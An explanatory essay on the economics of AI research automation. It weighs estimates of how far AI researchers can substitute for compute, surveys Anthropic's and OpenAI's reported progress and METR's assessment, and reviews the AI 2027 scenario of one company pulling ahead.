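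The model also treats all employees as identical, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. To allow for doubtful data, Whitfill and Wu ran simulations with random errors in each variable. The standard errors roughly doubled, to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for frontier experiments. The two main estimates are still far apart with those errors, so better measurements alone may not settle which version is right. There is some evidence for the frontier-experiments version, because adding the size of the training runs to the equation completely changes the elasticity, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the correct measure.

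*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It suggests that a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute and see which teams make more progress. The laboratory could save money by using AI systems in place of human researchers. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

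### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Davidson doesn't think the factory estimates are much of a guide to AI research. They usually come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also compare larger workforces with smaller ones, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a laboratory would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one.

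If that guess is right, a ceiling of 4 is already too low, because better researchers could exceed it with the same chips. But eight people's guesses about an imaginary laboratory are weak evidence. Some of the best researchers' advantage may also come from getting more compute than their colleagues, which they couldn't all do at once.

Long-run estimates of the elasticity also tend to be higher than short-run ones, probably because companies need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers may have nowhere to put them, but in ten years its owners can redesign the building. Davidson thinks AI researchers that work quickly could redesign a laboratory's methods in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if the redesign needs experiments, because the chips limit how fast those can run.

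Much of his case depends on making experiments smaller or choosing them better. Researchers with plenty of time could plan each test more carefully, stop hopeless ones early, and try an idea in a small model before a large one. And if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This effectively doubles both K and L, so under the formula Y doubles for any value of r.

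This would remove the bottleneck, unless experiments have to grow with the models. A laboratory that uses better software to train a more capable model also needs more capable models in its experiments, so the number of frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments now, yet software progress hasn't slowed.

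This is his best evidence, because it concerns what actually happened in AI. But the training runs grew throughout that period, and researchers may have found improvements that nobody could have found, or used, at the old size. If so, the past ten years show that researchers can manage with fewer large experiments while the largest models keep growing. That growth would stop if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

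Davidson's last argument is that a laboratory needs only one good route to progress. It could extrapolate from small experiments, build better tools around an existing model, or have AI generate training data, and it would choose whichever route needs the least experimental compute. These routes exist, but they still use compute. For example, a model needs chips to generate data, and the laboratory has to train another model to find out whether the data is any good.

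He concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 hard to believe. This is an informed guess, based on conversations with AI researchers and his own list of what they could do with unlimited help. He also says that the exact value of r within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The worked example only partly supports this, because with 1,000 times the labour, progress is already three times as fast at r = 0 as at r = −0.2.

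Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines one as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in less than a year with no new hardware. If efficiency normally triples each year, that gain would take about ten and a half years at the normal pace, so an explosion would need progress to average more than ten times that pace. A ceiling of 4 would rule this out, but a ceiling of 32 would allow it as long as new ideas don't become much harder to find along the way.

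### Gains that appear only at scale

The growth of the largest models seems to account for much of what people call software progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency nearly tripled each year, which comes to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions produced this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved.

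Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Together, they made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as one built on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the changes partly overlapped. The total gain stayed below 100 times even after including other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixtures of experts.

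Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings changed with scale. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the reducible error, the part that training can remove, by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the transformer. This small difference compounds as compute grows, so the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest standard and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. By extrapolation, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of large models in 2017, and an early form of it would be 352 times as efficient at the scale of 2023.

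A better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data also helped large models more than small ones. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute would make its model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times the data. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, it would increase both about 3.2-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 models.

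Multiplied together, all the gains they could account for come to a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the total. A laboratory that had stayed with runs of 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20-fold in the same period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years.

These figures are less certain than they look. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest run took about 2 × 10^17 operations, so reaching the scale of 2023 meant extrapolating about 65,000-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two networks' rates of improvement by a quarter in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold,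 even though they kept the curves matched to the small-scale results. They also did not test datasets or any post-2023 methods, such as training models to reason.

The figures have also changed since the paper first appeared. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes an earlier version that extended the estimates to 2025. Forethought used that version to calculate that if every training run since 2017 had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of that slower progress would have come from the transformer.

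Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the importance of scale, because they assumed that a mixture of experts, the design DeepSeek uses, halves the compute needed at any size. Forethought cites two studies that found much larger savings, 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20. In both studies, the savings grew with the amount of compute. DeepSeek's method for coping with few chips may therefore be even more useful to a company with many.

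### If software progress itself needs chips

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T)·T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving the algorithms from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because there is too little training compute to benefit from the better algorithms. A company with brilliant AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would then stop making progress, even if it could run every experiment it needed.

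They also offer a less gloomy explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large machines because their employers kept buying larger machines. Nobody had much reason to look for the best way to use a fixed number of chips, though university laboratories do some of this. AI researchers with that goal might find savings that people have overlooked, but past data can't show how many there are.

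A good idea may also look unimpressive in a small experiment. A team with few chips could discover something as valuable as the transformer and discard it, while a large laboratory would see its value at once. Gundlach and colleagues' own work suggests that this problem has limits. With only eight chips, they detected the transformer's growing advantage by training models of many sizes and comparing the trends. But they knew which idea to test, and their extrapolation was too rough to predict whether a billion-dollar run would pay off.

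The same effect makes secrets harder for large companies to keep. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would far outperform an LSTM at today's scale, so somebody would soon have noticed the advantage. If the ideas that matter become obvious to anyone with a big enough cluster, several companies with many chips are likely to find them at about the same time.

### A small team, a large company and a chip supplier

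The production function also applies to two competitors. Suppose a large company has 100 units of chips and 10 units of research labour, and a small team has one unit of chips. The middle column shows how much labour the team needs to improve its software as fast as the company, again with a = 0.5. The last column shows how much 1% more chips speeds up software improvement at a laboratory with 100 units of labour per unit of chips.

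| r | Labour the small team needs | Gain from 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | No amount is enough | 0.91% |
| −0.2 | About 48 million units | 0.72% |
| 0 | 1,000 units | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | 148 units | 0.09% |

Even in the last row, where chips and people are good substitutes, the team needs nearly 15 times as much labour as the company. If the company employs 1,000 researchers and the team has 100, each member of the team must do the work of 148 of the company's researchers. The formula describes a steady pace of progress, so it leaves out the chance that one person has a decisive idea. A small team that hopes to build AGI first is betting on such an idea, and on recognising it in a small experiment.

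Automated researchers make a small team's position worse, because they run on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, their number depends on a company's inference compute and the efficiency of its software. If the elasticity is high, a large company could use its chips to run automated researchers in place of experiments, while a small team could run few of either. The best time for a small team is therefore before AI can do most of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models that transition with a share of tasks that only people can do, which shrinks as AI improves. A team with exceptional people loses its advantage as that share falls.

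A low elasticity makes the large company's lead safer but slower to grow. Smaller rivals can't catch up by hiring, and stolen software helps them less because they lack the chips to develop it further. But the large company can't pull far ahead of a rival with a similar stock of chips, because chips limit both to about the same extent. If r is zero or above, a company that automates research a few months early might turn that head start into a much larger lead. The frontier-experiments estimates and the importance of scale both suggest that the elasticity is low, at least for improvements to the largest models. That makes a close finish between several chip-rich companies more likely than one of them pulling far ahead. Smaller gains, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, may depend much less on big experiments.

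A chip supplier can expect strong sales in any of these cases, because its customers need chips either for experiments or to run AI researchers. The elasticity affects how much power the supplier has over those customers. For a laboratory that minimises its costs, the gain from 1% more of an input equals that input's share of spending. With r at −0.5, a laboratory rich in AI researchers would spend 91% of its research budget on experimental compute, and a supplier that cut it off would nearly stop its progress. With r at 0.5, the share is 9%, and a laboratory that already had enough chips to run its AI researchers could manage for a while without new deliveries.

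## Anthropic and OpenAI: AI research done by AI

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were using their own models for much of their research. A company can use a new model as soon as training ends, often months before customers get it. If the model speeds up development of its successor, the company benefits while its competitors still have only the previous generation. This is the most plausible way for one company to reach AGI alone, because competitors can buy the same chips but don't have access to the unreleased model.

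METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic was progressing faster in autumn 2026 because of models it hadn't released. The company finished training one of them in July and two more by October.

### How the loop works

The software feedback loop has four steps:

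1. People and AI systems find a better training method.
2. The laboratory uses it to train a model that is more capable than the same chips could have produced before.
3. Researchers use the new model to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next.
4. They find the next improvement sooner, and the loop starts again.

Every step runs on chips the laboratory already has. Training is usually the slowest step, but some improvements, such as better tools built around an existing model, don't require it.

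The loop doesn't necessarily speed up, because good ideas get harder to find. AI developers have already removed duplicate text from their training data, for example, so they can't gain from doing it again. Each new model has to help researchers enough to make up for the growing difficulty.

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. This could happen in a laboratory where people still did part of the work, and full automation would not guarantee it, because ideas might run out quickly enough to slow progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, meaning an AI that designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached this stage and that reaching it was not inevitable.

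### What the laboratories measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published a post on measuring the pace of AI development, including an index of how much of the company's research had been taken over by AI. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far Claude had automated it. In August Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning that it did the work while people supervised, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

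A share of 26% would not by itself make research much faster. If Claude did that work without taking any staff time and nothing else changed, the same staff could finish about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain has to come from Claude's help with the other 74%.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had built what it called an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

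OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The increase is still large, and it suggests that OpenAI's managers think running these models is worth giving up some experiments.

It is harder to tell whether AI can choose what to research. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions on research questions with those of its human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did better 64% of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product on its own past decisions, but the test does at least measure judgement rather than speed.

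*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a less favourable outside test. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have since trained stronger models. But the result is consistent with the laboratories' own benchmarks, on which models outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation tasks and still fail at most complex debugging.

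### From productivity to pace

Most evidence on how much AI speeds up technical work comes from asking the people who use it, and they tend to overestimate the gain. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools and found that developers from the original group took 18% less time and new recruits 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect. The true gain may be much higher, because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment could be the ones that benefit most.

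In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates, reporting that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview and, in October, about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR treated the October figure, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

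Even an accurate figure for individual productivity wouldn't show how fast research is progressing overall. Staff who write code 12 times as fast still have to wait for experiments, and if researchers' work is a poor substitute for chips, that wait soon limits progress. Anthropic wrote that for overall progress to double, AI would have to help its staff about ten times as much as it did at the time, which implies a productivity gain of around 40 times. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that progress would double once researchers worked as if they were five times as fast. A gain of 12 times would therefore be more than enough to double progress by Redwood's guess, but far too little by Anthropic's.

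### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR tried to avoid this problem by measuring the models themselves. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and figures on its spending on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews.

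The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged overall that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

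Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An outsider who follows only public releases will therefore notice an acceleration late.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. Its best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times the original pace without AI, so AI was making its research about 1.7 times as fast. This would be consistent with Anthropic's public risk report in August, in which Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

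METR still thought the August report had understated the acceleration. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the speed-up just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

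The doubling may be too high. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Anthropic also told METR that AI had helped mainly by assisting people and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

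Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR lives on donations and takes no payment from the laboratories, though it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to look both fast and safe.

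Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, Anthropic's advantage includes both its models and its knowledge of how to use them for research. Ideas like that have usually leaked, as the transformer's history and DeepSeek's progress show, but a lead of a few months may be enough to matter.

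### When the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop could keep itself going. Anthropic's staff and chips were growing throughout. Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if they stopped growing, and answer with a condition on elasticities, which here measure how much one thing changes, in per cent, when another rises by 1%:

direct effect + (effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

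The direct effect is how much a 1% improvement in algorithms changes the rate at which people find further improvements. It is well below 1 in most industries, because ideas get harder to find. The product in brackets is the loop through AI. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the loop adds 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and progress gradually slows, but if the loop adds 0.6, the sum is 1.1 and each improvement raises the growth rate.

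Nobody can observe these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three quantities that are easier to estimate:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. A 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency (one natural-log unit) adds about 6.5 points to the Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to it had raised the company's research productivity by more than about 15%.

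They then estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had firmly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If productivity had risen fourfold since then, as staff reported for Mythos Preview, the gain per point would be:

ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 9%

That is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is too high. The twofold gain in METR's survey of technical workers gives only 4%. But both figures are averages over a period in which AI went from helping a little to helping a lot, so the latest index points probably added more than the early ones. In October, Anthropic's staff reported twice as large a gain from the best internal model as they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had also doubled, that would meet the 15% condition as long as the two models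 were less than about 4.5 index points apart. But the reported doubling almost certainly overstates the change in research effort, because labour is only one input.

The threshold itself is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Other published estimates give very different answers in the same formula, even with research inputs still tripling each year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Where the estimate comes from | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
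|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× | Epoch AI, all software improvements | 2.1 | 7% |

With Epoch AI's figure, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research inputs may have grown more than threefold, given how much more compute OpenAI now uses for coding models, and that would push the threshold back up.

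A loop that passes the test can later stop passing it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it infinitely efficient cuts it only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is better at problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as making code run faster, than at inventing new model designs. A lab could improve quickly on benchmarks for a while without getting much closer to AGI.

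### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, points out a flaw in the usual models of research, which treat researchers as interchangeable. In those models, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (capability) from how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute (efficiency).

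A software intelligence explosion needs both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but progress is still held up by the tasks that people do. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

For each of the two, Tadepalli calculates a return, and both returns must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 in natural logs:

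efficiency return = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software, adjusts for how poorly the tasks AI does can substitute for the tasks people do, and gets a capability return of 3.45.

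That number depends heavily on the test tasks resembling real research. Under the 60% rule, the work only people can do should have shrunk by about 70% between February and August 2026, but the share that Claude did not lead fell by only about a quarter on Anthropic's index. Putting that slower rate into Tadepalli's formula gives a capability return of about 0.8, which would rule out an explosion. The comparison is rough because a company may not yet use AI for everything it can do, and six months of data starting near zero are a poor basis for a trend. Still, the capability return may be closer to the threshold than 3.45 is.

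Tadepalli's own uncertainty is wide too. He drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence:

| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% figure is the share of draws that met both conditions, and different ranges would change it. He warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. In 80% of draws, efficiency was the weaker of the two.

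The model also leaves out the compute used for training and experiments. It includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments can't stop an explosion in the model. If Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments results are right, this omission makes 49% too high. Other omissions push the figure down. AI never fully automates research in the model, and an AI with better research judgement than any person counts only as a more efficient one.

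### How fast an explosion would be

Forethought's researchers asked a similar question earlier but assumed a laboratory that had already automated all its research. The answer then depends only on the return on software research, not on capability. Eth and Davidson put this return between 1 and 4 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson and Houlden used 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is near the bottom of the first range and well inside the second.

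A return slightly above 1 technically means an explosion, but a slow one. The table assumes full automation, a fixed stock of chips, no duplicated work and six months for the first doubling of software efficiency.

| Return | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
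| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 4.1 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 4 | 41% shorter | 1.2 years |

The loop is less than a year faster with a return of 1.07 than with a return of exactly 1. In that time, rivals could catch up and chip makers could build new factories.

Davidson's definition of an explosion, a 100,000-fold gain in under a year, is much more demanding. At a return of 1.2, the first doubling would have to take less than seven weeks, and even at 4 it would have to take less than five months. Doubling that fast might be possible if full automation suddenly gave a laboratory hundreds of thousands of researchers and they didn't need many experiments. So Davidson's estimate of 10% to 40% and Tadepalli's 49% are for different events, and Davidson's is for the one that would put a single company far ahead.

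### What would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is too weak now, while Tadepalli finds that an explosion is about as likely as not in his simulations. They agree almost exactly on the return to research (1 and 1.07). Their conclusions differ mainly because they look at different periods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has actually helped since early 2025, when people still did most of the work. Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, after AI has taken over nearly all the tasks and the supply of AI labour grows in step with its efficiency. The loop could easily be too weak now and become strong enough for an explosion later.

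Better data on efficiency would help most with both calculations. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning everything else together would remove 24%. None of the runs in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Estimates of that growth in his sources range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The ideal figure would be how quickly the cost of running a frontier model falls at a fixed level of performance.

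To learn how much each capability point adds to research, a lab could give a new model to some randomly chosen teams, leave the others with the old one, and compare their progress. It would also need to publish how it divides its research budget between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, since a gain in productivity means less if the lab used 100 times as much compute to get it. Much of this information already exists. METR saw Anthropic's figures for algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, but Anthropic redacted the details.

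### What a head start is worth

Suppose two equal labs both learn to double their pace with AI, but one does so three months before the other. In those three months, the leader makes six months' worth of ordinary progress and its rival makes three. Once the rival has also doubled its pace, it can cover the difference in six weeks, so the leader stays only six weeks ahead.

But if the pace doubles again every six months, the same head start grows, and after two years the laboratory that began first is 45 months of ordinary progress ahead. One company could therefore end up far in front if the acceleration sustains itself and rivals can't copy what the company has, whereas a one-off speed-up leaves several companies close together.

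At the end of 2026, the evidence favours a close race. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their progress in automating research within weeks of each other, and the best public models from the three leading companies were only a few points apart. But METR has not published a similar study of OpenAI or Google, and the three companies' unreleased models might be further apart than their public ones.

The leader could also widen the gap by keeping its best model private for longer, because followers can't learn from the answers of an unreleased model. But it would lose the income from selling that model, which helps pay for its chips. It could do this only as long as investors or income from its older models covered the loss.

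## AI 2027: a scenario in which one company gets there first

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a company that keeps its best models in-house to speed up its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors invented the company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. They imagined its competitors 3 to 9 months behind. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

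### How OpenBrain gets ahead

OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research. In early 2026 these models make the company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, counting the time that experiments take. By January 2027 a model called Agent-2 has raised the multiplier to 3. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, officially because the model is dangerous, but also because the company would rather use it for research.

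In March its successor, Agent-3, can write code better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders would at 30 times their normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding is one part of research and each extra coder helps less than the one before. By June it is ten times as fast, and OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies and 25% for their experiments.

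AI doesn't speed up the delivery of chips, though. Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that about half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, so:

total speed-up = (1 + algorithmic speed-up) ÷ 2

With an algorithmic speed-up of ten, the total is 5.5, which they round to five.

Chips also determine which competitors can keep up. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal Agent-2, copying it in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. By August the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain but working at half its pace, mainly because it lacks compute. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, DeepCent has 10%, and all US companies together have 70%.

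Together, the other US companies therefore have two and a half times as much compute as OpenBrain. In July they release models nearly as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and selling a cheaper version of Agent-3. AI 2027 doesn't fully explain why the other companies remain so far behind. OpenBrain's staff share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Real laboratories have caught up quickly under similar conditions.

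By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed, and algorithmic progress has also sped up about 50-fold. That would require AI researchers to be fairly good substitutes for chips. If the stock of chips is fixed and the production function gives labour and compute equal weights, a 50-fold speedup is possible only if r is above about −0.18. Most of Davidson's range for r would allow that, but if Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments results are right, OpenBrain couldn't get anywhere near that pace.

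### What happens to a three-month lead

Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader and reaches every milestone three months later, however fast they both go. If progress becomes four times as fast, the leader makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in a year, so the rival is four times as far behind.

gap in progress = lead in months × speed-up

The table applies this to the speeds in *AI 2027*, assuming each speed lasts three months. In the scenario the pace keeps rising, so the gaps on those dates would be smaller than those in the table.

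| Date in the scenario | Algorithmic speed-up | Three-month lead, in months of ordinary algorithmic progress | The same lead, counting compute as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5× | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| January 2027 | 3× | 9 | 6 |
| March 2027 | 4× | 12 | 7.5 |
| June 2027 | 10× | 30 | 16.5 |
| August 2027 | 25× | 75 | 39 |
| September 2027 | 50× | 150 | 76.5 |

Acceleration alone therefore changes how much better the leader's system is when its rival gets to AGI, but not who is first or by how many months. In the scenario, US officials worry that a six-month lead might be enough to leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattacks.

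The rival also has to keep making the same progress as the leader, which is harder with fewer chips. DeepCent's AI makes its research 10 times as fast in August, a figure OpenBrain reached in June, so DeepCent is two months behind at that point. But it has half as much compute, and new export controls make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink.

### How the scenario has held up

AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. It also reports that AI was helping with research less than predicted, mostly because the project had overestimated how much AI helped at the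 start. Growth in compute was mostly on schedule.

If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. AI Futures Project moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff. The group was grading its own forecast and had some freedom in choosing the method. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a pace of 75%, but the group preferred the lower figure because nearly half of those predictions were about compute.

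The scenario was less accurate about who would be ahead. The leading US companies turned out to be 0 to 2 months apart, rather than the 3 to 9 months in the scenario. One reader objected that naming a leader no longer made sense, since the companies were ahead in different things. A company with a one-month lead that is progressing at twice the normal speed is only two months of ordinary progress ahead, far less than OpenBrain ever is.

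Later evidence fits the predicted acceleration better. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which by the formula above makes total progress 1.45 times as fast. METR's best guesses about Anthropic in October imply that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's uncertainty is wide enough that Anthropic could have been ahead of the scenario or behind it, but the company was at least close.

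The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

### Low's objection

Hamish Low argued in May 2025 that AGI would come from an ecosystem of companies, and that the idea of a single firm building it was misleading. He made one claim about who controls a laboratory and another about how fast it can progress.

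Low thought *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain's managers too much freedom. In the scenario, only the US president can stop the company, but Low thought several other people could. OpenBrain spends its revenue on compute and has to keep raising money, so its investors would have a say in what it does. It would also need a cloud company to pay for data centres, or a much larger investor if it built its own. OpenAI's plan to build data centres, for example, reduced its dependence on Microsoft but made it depend on SoftBank and Oracle.

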